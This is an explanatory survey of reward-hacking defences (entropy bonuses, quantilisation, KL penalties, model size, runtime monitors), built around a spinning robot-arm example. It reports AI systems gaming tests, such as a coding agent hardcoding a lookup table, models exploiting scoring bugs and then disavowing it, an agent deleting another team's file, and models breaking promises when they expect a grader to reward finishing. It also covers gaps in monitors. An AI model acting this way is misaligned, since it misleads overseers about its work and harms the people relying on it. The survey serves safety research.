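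### An entropy bonus

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's choice is. For a policy π in a given state, it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

summed over the actions a. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Maximum-entropy training adds it to the reward, so the agent maximises the expected sum of

r + α × H(π)

over the episode, where α sets how much unpredictability is worth.

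The agent can then choose where to act randomly. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained an agent to cross a map with penalised regions near the start. It moved predictably past those regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around a new obstacle they added later. A standard agent always hit the obstacle. Adding noise to its actions got it past the obstacle but also sent it into the penalised regions.

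Eysenbach and Levine also proved that the method protects against some errors in the reward. Imagine an adversary that sees the policy and then replaces the reward r with a worse one, r′. In the simplest case, with a single choice of action, the adversary must keep

log Σ exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ ε,

which prevents it from lowering any action's reward by more than ε. (This ε is the adversary's budget and has nothing to do with ε-greedy.) The theorem states that maximising reward plus entropy, with α = 1, is equivalent to maximising the return that remains after the adversary has done its worst.

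In one example, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, and an adversary has a budget of 1 for lowering those rewards. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can use its whole budget on that action and cut the agent's reward to 1. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73 percent of the time, so the adversary has to divide its budget, and the agent still averages at least 1.31.

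Eysenbach and Levine scored trained policies on four simulated control tasks, using the worst reward the theorem allows, and only maximum-entropy training did well. This confirms the theorem, but the theorem covers only rewards that are not much lower than the original, so the experiment doesn't show that maximum-entropy training helps when somebody has written a bad reward.

For the arm, the bonus replaces one needless movement with another. If the wrist's speed doesn't affect anything else, the best maximum-entropy policy chooses a speed v with probability proportional to exp(0.1 × |v| / α). The average speeds are:

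| Weight on entropy, α | Average wrist speed (radians per second) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| Very large | 3.0 |

The wrist never comes to rest because a still wrist is predictable and earns no entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine found that the bonus makes a policy robust only when its weight, α, is relatively large, and at those weights the wrist mostly shakes at random.

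### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation as a way to optimise without going to extremes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilising agent starts from a base distribution of options, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. The agent ranks these options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random.

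The method comes with a guarantee. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Discarding the lower-scoring options leaves a fraction q of the probability, and rescaling that fraction to add up to 1 divides each remaining probability by q. No option can therefore gain more than this factor:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let c(a) be the harm that option a does, which is zero or more. The expected harm is then

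Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a) / q,

so it is at most the base distribution's expected harm divided by q.

Suppose each option is a complete policy for the arm, and 1 percent of the trusted policies spin the wrist. A quantiliser that draws from the top 10 percent then spins the wrist at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10 percent of the time. With the speed bonus in the reward, the rate reaches 10 percent, because every policy that spins the wrist outscores every policy that doesn't. A maximiser would always spin it. A quantiliser that draws from the top 1 percent would also always spin it, so drawing from too small a top fraction removes the protection.

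The derivation doesn't depend on how c is defined, so nobody has to name or measure the harm. The same bound covers a spinning wrist, a dragging hip and a fault that nobody has noticed. MIRI reports Taylor's further result that quantilisation is the best strategy with this guarantee.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The first premise is a trusted base distribution. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where such distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error under them. For a robot arm, recordings of a skilled operator might serve as the base distribution. A search like Eureka has no such recordings, and its own policies are a poor substitute because each was trained to maximise a generated reward. If half of those policies spin, the bound on the probability of spinning is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed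 1. Random motor commands would be easy to sample, but hardly any would bring the fingertip to the target and keep it there.

Demski and Garrabrant also worry that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. The arm has a mild form of this problem. As q falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the average return and the share of spinning policies both rise steadily.

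The guarantee also depends on harm being low on average under the base distribution. If an accident does 1,000 units of harm and occurs in 1 percent of trusted policies, the expected harm is 10 units, and quantilising at 10 percent can raise it to 100. MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out why hidden benefits matter as well as hidden harms. Let U be the measured reward and I everything of value that it leaves out. If I averages at least −k over the demonstrations and never exceeds c, the quantiliser's expected true performance is at least

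(its expected U) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

Suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. These average to zero, so k is zero. But if the harmful half scores higher on U, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 keeps only that half and loses 100, as the formula allows. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

The third premise is that the agent makes only one choice. Suppose trusted operators turn a wrist at full speed on 10 percent of steps, chosen independently, and the motor burns out only if the wrist spins at full speed for all 200 steps. The operators would burn it out with probability 0.1²⁰⁰. If full speed scores highest, an agent that quantilises at every step, always picking from the top 10 percent of actions, spins the wrist at full speed on every step and always burns out the motor. Quantilising once, over policies for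 the whole episode, would keep the probability to at most ten times 0.1²⁰⁰.

Repeated choice is less of a problem if harm simply adds up. If each spinning step causes the same wear, the operators cause 20 units per episode and the agent causes 200, which is still within the factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes this kind of assumption, treating harm as an unknown penalty in the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

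Engineers can also turn one draw into many by accident. If they draw a clean policy with a return of −6, find it disappointing and keep drawing until a policy returns more than +100, they will end up with one that spins the wrist.

#### Corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilisation to rewards that are badly wrong in a few states. They first proved that no agent can do well without assumptions about the errors. If every state's reward might be corrupt in any way, the observed rewards don't show which behaviour is better, and any policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

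Their positive result assumes that:

- at most k of the N states are corrupt;
- the agent can reach every state and stay there;
- high rewards are common, so that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ.

The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in it. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most k / ((1 − δ)N). A sound state gives at least δ per step. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), and the average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, is then at most

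1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06 on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1.

The experiments used a 5-by-5 grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9 and the empty tiles gave 0.1. These are the average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
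|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with 10% random actions | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, which favours higher-valued actions | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Action noise was useless here, as it was for the arm. The quantiliser did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because in each run it either picked a goal tile or got stuck on the corrupt one. A fair draw among these tiles would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. Most of the results are close to that, but with one goal tile, the results at the two higher thresholds were far lower. Most tiles in the grid have a low reward, which breaks the third assumption, so the theoretical bound doesn't apply.

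Robots usually can't earn their reward by staying in one state. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies doesn't solve this, because many of those policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. For example, a robot arm could spin its wrist in many slightly different ways. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from different states, but they say it is unsuitable for practical use.

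#### Tests on recorded human play

Carey built a practical quantiliser by ranking recordings of people playing a game, keeping the top fraction, and training a network to imitate them. There were three tasks, each with a flawed reward:

- In Mountain Car, the reward was for being far to the right, and the maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line.
- In Hopper, the reward was for leaning forward, and the one-legged robot leaned until it fell over.
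- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilisers beat the maximising agents on true performance in all three tasks. Quantilising at 1 percent also clearly beat simply imitating all the recordings on Hopper, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Video Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee did not predict where the method would work best.

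#### Keeping the best of n

A similar method to quantilisation, which takes little computation, is to draw n options from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest score. This method can choose an option a only if a is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × D(a). The same bound therefore holds with n in place of 1/q.

As a rough model of a search like Eureka's, suppose 1 percent of the reward functions that a language model writes lead to a spinning wrist, and the policies trained on them have the highest fitness. The chance that the best of 16 independent candidates spins the wrist is then 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. With 400 candidates, it is about 98 percent. Eureka's later rounds build on earlier winners, so its candidates aren't independent and its true figures would differ.

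Experiments on language models show the same pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n responses to each prompt and the one scored highest by an imperfect learned reward is chosen. A separate reward model served as the true reward. As n grew, the true reward of the chosen response eventually fell. The paper proposes hedging, which weakens the selection to the point where the true reward peaks. In one setting, where the two rewards disagreed only about the top 5 percent of responses, hedging earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. Finding that peak requires at least some measurements of the true reward, and for a robot with a generated reward, a success test is often the only source of them.

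*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the problem to rewards that are accurate only on typical responses. It proposes subtracting a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, so a high score alone doesn't guarantee that a response is selected. KL regularisation applies a similar penalty during training.

### KL regularisation

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀:

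KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a)).

Training then maximises

(expected reward) − β × KL(π, π₀).

When developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements, they penalise the model for departing from a reference model. The learned reward is most reliable on text like the reference model's, so the penalty protects against errors that the reward makes only on very different text.

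For a single choice among options, the best policy has a simple form. It picks option a with probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(reward / β). Suppose again that 1 percent of the trusted policies for the arm spin the wrist, and that they return +114 while the clean ones return −6. The table shows how often the arm spins, and what happens if a language model writes the same reward with every term ten times larger:

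| Method | Original reward | Reward ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| KL regularisation, β = 1,200 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| KL regularisation, β = 120 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| KL regularisation, β = 20 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 10% | 10% |

The quantiliser uses only the order of the scores, not their size. The right weight for KL regularisation depends on the scale of the reward, a weakness it shares with hardcoded penalties.

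#### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high expected reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and doing no better than it at the real task.

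The trick is to produce an enormous error very occasionally. Take an error above some size t and raise its probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the expected reward. The KL cost depends on how rare the error was to begin with:

| Original chance of an error above t | t | New chance | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
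| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for gaining the extra reward shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger, whereas with the light tail it stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, with light tails, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the error probably isn't independent in practice.

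The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high reward, but a policy that used the best example 1 percent of the time would have gained only 0.026 in reward, too little to justify a KL divergence of about 13.

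The arm's reward can't have a heavy tail because its joints have a top speed, but a generated reward easily could. If a language model writes 1 / distance as the reward for approaching a point on a table, and the reference policy's final positions are spread evenly around that point, the chance of a reward above t falls as 1/t². Adding a small constant to the distance, or otherwise capping the reward, removes the heavy tail. But the arm with the spinning wrist shows that a capped reward can still outweigh a weak penalty.

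#### Choosing what to penalise, and how much

The usual penalty compares the two policies' actions one state at a time. A slight push on the wrist at every step may look ordinary but build up to a fast spin. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in probability. In both heavy-tailed rows of the table above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and doesn't shrink, although it would with a heavier tail.

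"Correlated Proxies" proves that penalising a policy for differing from a reference policy in how often it visits each state guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. Less of this penalty is needed when the given and true rewards are closely correlated. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, penalising differences in visits gave better true performance than penalising differences in the choice of actions. In some of these settings, it was hard to find a weight for the action penalty that both prevented hacking and allowed a real improvement on the reference policy.

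Sometimes no such weight exists. Suppose the arm's reference policy reaches the target slowly and returns −20. Clean, fast reaching returns −6 at a divergence of 5, and reaching with a spinning wrist returns +114 at a divergence of 20. Clean reaching beats the reference policy only if 5β is less than 14 (β < 2.8), and it beats the spinning wrist only if 15β is more than 120 (β > 8). Training therefore favours the spinning wrist when β is below 6.7 and the slow reference policy when β is above it.

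Opryshko and colleagues describe the same tension in defences that keep a policy near a safe reference, which suppress hacking but often limit legitimate improvement too. In their three simulated robot tasks, a policy frozen at a safe starting point, after early training on hack-free data, did much worse than one trained on the true reward. Even a regularisation weight that allows improvement can make movement rougher. In the Stanford students' lifting task, KL regularisation raised success to 93 percent but more than doubled jerky motion.

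## Smaller models

Using a smaller model limits what the policy can learn, whereas KL regularisation limits how far training moves it from behaviour people already trust. The argument for this defence is that exploiting a faulty reward takes capability, and smaller models have less of it, so they should hack less.

A system like Eureka uses a huge language model to write the reward and a fairly small neural network as the policy that controls the robot. The argument for smaller models applies only to the policy, because training pushes only the policy to raise the return. With a smaller language model, the policy would still be trained to raise the return, and the reward would probably be worse. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka did worse with GPT-3.5 than with its successor, GPT-4.

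### Hacks that need almost no capability

If the spinning arm's network set the speed of each joint directly and were shrunk until it ignored its inputs, it would have two adjustable numbers, one constant speed for each joint. Setting both to the maximum would spin both joints, for a return of +140, while setting both to zero would keep the arm still, for a return of −100. No pair of constants could bring the fingertip to the target and hold it there, because a shoulder turning at constant speed would carry the fingertip past the target.

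To reach the target, the network has to slow the shoulder as it gets closer, for instance by setting

shoulder speed = k × (target angle − shoulder angle).

This takes at least two inputs and a suitable k. If the state gives the target as a pair of coordinates, the network must also convert them into an angle. So the hack is much easier to learn than the task, and the smallest possible network learns only the hack.

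When the weight on the speed bonus is halved, the two-number network still spins both joints, while a network that can reach earns more reward by spinning the wrist while it reaches. The success test catches only the first hack, so people can at least see that the smaller network has failed.

Some hacks do take skill. The network would need to know where the target is and when to reverse direction to earn the speed bonus by shaking the shoulder back and forth across it, so a network that can't learn to reach couldn't learn this hack either. Language models have found hacks that require skill. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code and disavowed such strategies when asked.

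### Larger policies in four simulations

The best evidence for the argument is still an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments and scored them on a true reward that training didn't use. They mainly varied the size of the policy's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

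The environments were road traffic with some self-driving cars, pandemic policy for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. These are the nine flawed rewards and the effect of a larger network:

| Environment | Flaw in the given reward | Lower true reward in larger policies? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
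| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Counts health too lightly | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

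Larger policies did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases. This happened with one of the four rewards that had a wrong weight, and with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in the wrong place.

The clearest case is a motorway where self-driving cars join from a slip road. The true reward favours short commutes, but the given reward favours high average speed. Small policies merged the self-driving cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Policies above a certain size kept the self-driving cars stopped on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the self-driving cars were stuck.

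Two of the other cases are more debatable. In the pandemic simulation, the larger policy imposed social distancing earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which many people would call good public policy. It scored badly because the true reward also included a penalty for the political damage of acting before the danger was visible. The larger insulin policy lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger policy's treatment still cost more overall. This is a failure only if the patient needs the cheapest treatment rather than the safest.

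In Riverraid, size helped. The given reward paid the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger policies shot less but flew better, and they earned more points by passing more checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic while the given reward stayed about the same. More testing for infection, which gives the pandemic policy better information, lowered the true reward slightly. With longer training, the true reward in Riverraid rose and then fell when the given reward put too little weight on smooth movement. A larger network had not caused a drop with this flaw, so a smaller network would probably not have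 prevented this one.

Checking beforehand that the given reward tracks the true one would not have caught most of these problems, because the two were strongly correlated across episodes in most cases, even after training. They were negatively correlated in only one of the environments tested, the slip road with average speed as the reward.

#### Sudden shifts and the detectors

In four of the five bad cases, the true reward fell abruptly at some network size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. It makes it hard to pick a safe size by starting small and watching the trend, because the trend can look fine right up to the drop. A designer who can't measure the true reward will miss the drop even when it happens, because the given reward goes up.

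One proposed partial remedy is a detector that compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked. For the slip road, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measures the distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current situation. It combines these distances into one score by taking their average or range, and a high score counts as a warning.

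Pan and colleagues tested this on 74 policies from the traffic and pandemic simulations, 38 of them labelled as problematic by one of the researchers. They measured how often a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50 percent. On the slip road with average speed as the reward, averaging the distances scored 53 or 55 percent, depending on the formula for distance, and using the range scored 71 percent. On the pandemic task, averaging scored 45 or 60 percent and the range scored 88 percent. But when the reward measured speed only near the merge, averaging scored 75 percent and the range scored 57 percent. Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task, and nobody could have known in advance which to use.

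The detectors also share a weakness with KL regularisation. They measure how much a larger policy differs from a small one, but the larger policy can differ because it is better, as in Riverraid. Runtime monitors, which check a deployed policy's behaviour directly, are another defence against sudden shifts.

### Language models of different sizes

Pan and colleagues expected hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. Some of the 2026 results on language models show more hacking in larger models, but others show less.

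The result closest to theirs comes from programming. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to solve programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The tests had three deliberate loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to everything, including the right answer. A complete set of tests, which training never used, served as the true reward. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and at most 0.1 on the complete ones.

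With the same training budget, the hack rate was 0.08 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 for one with 7 billion and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three different families all had hack rates between 0.45 and 0.50, so the result doesn't depend on one developer's model. There seems to be a size threshold, since the smallest model hardly ever found or used the loopholes and all the larger ones did.

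Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend in models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward looked only at the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing, so the easy hack was to refuse everything. A better reward also compared the answer with keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged the results:

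| Parameters (billions) | Hacking rate, form-only reward (%) | Hacking rate, better reward (%) | Answers worse than before training, better reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6 | 25.5 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 16.6 | 35.3 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 41.7 |
| 32 | 18.3 | 11.9 | 26.4 |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, but even the largest still hacked. Under the form-only reward, increasing model size from 8 to 32 billion parameters made almost no difference, and 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. The models and the judge all came from the same family, so the judge may miss some of the same errors they do.

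The training algorithm may matter as much as model size. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The hacking rate was 67 to 68 percent at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with the RLOO algorithm, but with DAPO it fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 percent at 8 billion.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, also found less hacking in stronger models, this time without training them. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked. A second, hidden set combined the same features in realistic ways. The measure of hacking is

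(share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. The largest gaps grew with task length, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

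The most blatant hack in *SpecBench* came from a strong agent, OpenAI's Codex. Asked to write a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, just as a search over generated rewards keeps a spinning arm that has the higher success rate.

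### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Most of the gap in *SpecBench* is not deliberate cheating. In a typical failure, an agent built a database in which each command worked by itself but the commands couldn't be combined. It passed all the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Beigi and colleagues' rule would not count this as a hack, because 35 percent is well above their cutoff of 10 percent. The lookup table would count as a hack under both definitions.

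A weak programmer who honestly tries to build the database could leave the same gap. Zhao and colleagues say that a positive gap reflects gaming of the visible tests, but their follow-up suggests that some of it reflects inability. When they let agents see tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 to 9 points, while the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points and several others barely moved. They conclude that some combinations are hard to implement. If hacking means choosing a worse policy when a better one was available, *SpecBench* overstates hacking most for the weakest models.

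Beigi and colleagues' rule can err in the other direction. A model that fails both sets of tests has a hack rate of zero, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 0.08 doesn't show that it solved the other problems honestly.

The difficulty of the hack relative to the task explains more. Refusing every question, like spinning at a constant speed, is easy even for the smallest model, while telling harmless pictures from risky ones is hard. In such cases, a more capable model can do the task instead of hacking. Exploiting a test harness requires some knowledge of how the harness works, so greater capability can make that hack possible. Simple hacks also occur in stronger models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text tasks for language models and found hacking in both mid-sized models and the strongest ones.

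It also matters whether the intended behaviour can earn as much reward as the hack. A working database passes every visible test, so an agent that can build one loses no reward by doing so. On the slip road, no honest policy could match the average speed of the policy that blocked the cars. Clean reaching also scores below the hack for the arm, returning −6 however large the network is. Greater capability can't remove hacks like these last two and only makes them easier to find.

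The last difference is the amount of training. In the main run by Beigi and colleagues, on a 14-billion-parameter model, hacking became sustained only at around step 164. Performance on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later collapsed to 0.12. Anyone who had stopped at step 100 would have concluded that this model hardly hacks. Smaller models might start sustained hacking later or never, and a comparison at one fixed amount of training can't distinguish between these possibilities.

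Hacking may rise with capability and then fall on tasks where honest work earns the full score, but it may never fall where the hack scores higher. This is a guess that fits the studies' combined results, because no single study here varied model size, training and the difficulty of the hack on one task with one measure.

### Newer models that cheat less

In December 2026, news reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public tests from the AI safety company Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another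 team was using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. These results count against the simple claim that more capable models hack more. They provide little evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in age, developer and training, any of which could explain the gaps.

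A low rate of reward hacking on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on others. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects much higher figures from earlier in the year. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and the model classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having looked up a known solution.

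A model may also behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the process that scores its answers, rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

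| Version of the model | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks more honest than the early one if it believes that the grader rewards honesty, and far less honest otherwise. An ordinary honesty test would show only one of these results. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls this disposition reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any idea of a grader, while a reward-seeker can behave perfectly for as long as it expects good behaviour to earn the reward.

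The early and late versions are the same model at the same size, so the change came from training. A developer who keeps a model small but trains it for longer may therefore lose some of the protection that small size offers, though the experiment didn't address whether a smaller model would change as much under the same training.

### What a smaller model gives up

A smaller model is cheap and needs no list of forbidden behaviours, but it is worse at the intended task as well as at hacking. In *SpecBench*, the weaker models matched the stronger ones on the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, so a team that switched to a smaller model would get worse software with the same visible test results. In Riverraid, a smaller policy would have flown worse and scored fewer points. In the image study, the smallest model hacked about twice as often as the largest, even with the better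 reward.

The trade can be worth making when the hack is clearly harder than the task. On the slip road, a small network merged its cars acceptably while a large one didn't. But the designers would have to know that the hack is harder. They would also need some measure of the true reward to find the size at which behaviour changes, and they could use that measure to correct the generated reward.

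No network size prevents reward hacking in the arm task. A network too small to reach the target spins both joints, while one large enough to reach it needs only one more parameter, a constant wrist speed, to gain another 120 in reward.

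## Runtime monitors on deployed agents

A team can also leave a faulty reward and its policy as they are and add a runtime monitor, a separate system that watches the deployed agent. The monitor observes certain quantities, checks whether they meet a condition, and intervenes if they do. For the arm, it could read the joint speeds and cut power to the motors if any joint has turned too fast for too long. Other monitors correct the agent's action or hand control to a simple, trusted controller.

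The main advantage is independence from the reward function. Unlike the weight on a hardcoded penalty, a monitor's limit is in physical units such as radians per second and doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. The policy has also had no training in getting round a monitor that was absent while it learned. (Monitors used during training lose this second benefit.)

The monitor's independence also means it doesn't correct the policy. An arm that learned to spin its wrist will start spinning it in every episode, and the monitor will have to intervene each time.

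### Stopping the arm

Suppose the monitor checks the joint speeds 20 times a second and cuts the power once a joint has stayed above 4 radians per second for 0.5 seconds. Clean reaching never triggers it, because the shoulder averages 1 radian per second and the wrist stays still. A wrist spinning at 6 radians per second turns 3 radians, just under half a revolution, before the power goes off. Without the monitor, it would turn 60 radians in a 10-second episode.

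But the arm needs 2 seconds to reach the target, so it stops a quarter of the way there, with its fingertip still 37.5 cm short. Restarting it produces the same result, and the arm never does its task. Other interventions turn out differently:

| Intervention | Total wrist turn in 10 seconds (radians) | Reaches the target? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Yes |
| Cut the power after 0.5 seconds | 3 | No |
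| Hold the wrist to 4 radians per second | 40 | Yes |
| Hand over to a simple controller after 0.5 seconds | 3 | Yes |

The simple controller in the last row keeps the wrist still and turns the shoulder in proportion to the remaining angle. It gives the best result, but a team that has such a controller hardly needs a trained policy for this task. On harder tasks, the trusted controller is usually less capable than the policy, so handing control to it reduces performance.

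A wrist spinning at 3.9 radians per second would never trigger the monitor, though it would make about six revolutions per episode.

### What has to be true for a monitor to work

A monitor prevents harm only if the unsafe behaviour shows in what it observes, the monitor detects the behaviour in time, and its intervention leads to a safe state.

A real design shows how the observations can fall short. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, built a wheeled robot that takes commands from a language model. The commands are Move, Turn and Stop. Before the robot moves a distance d, a rule reads its laser distance sensor and checks that, in every direction close to its heading,

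(distance to the nearest obstacle) − d ≥ (safety margin).

The rule doesn't cover Turn or Stop, which Zhang and colleagues consider inherently safe, so a robot that turned on the spot forever would pass, even if it were carrying a long pole. The designers of the arm made a similar mistake earlier when they penalised only the shoulder.

Timing becomes a problem once the arm's hand is holding something. Three radians of roll is harmless when the hand is empty, but it leaves a cup of water almost upside down. To keep the tilt under 0.5 radians, the monitor would have to stop a wrist turning at full speed within about 0.08 seconds, which is less than two check intervals and too short to tell a spin from a brief quick movement. If braking from full speed takes 0.1 seconds, the wrist turns another 0.3 radians before it stops.

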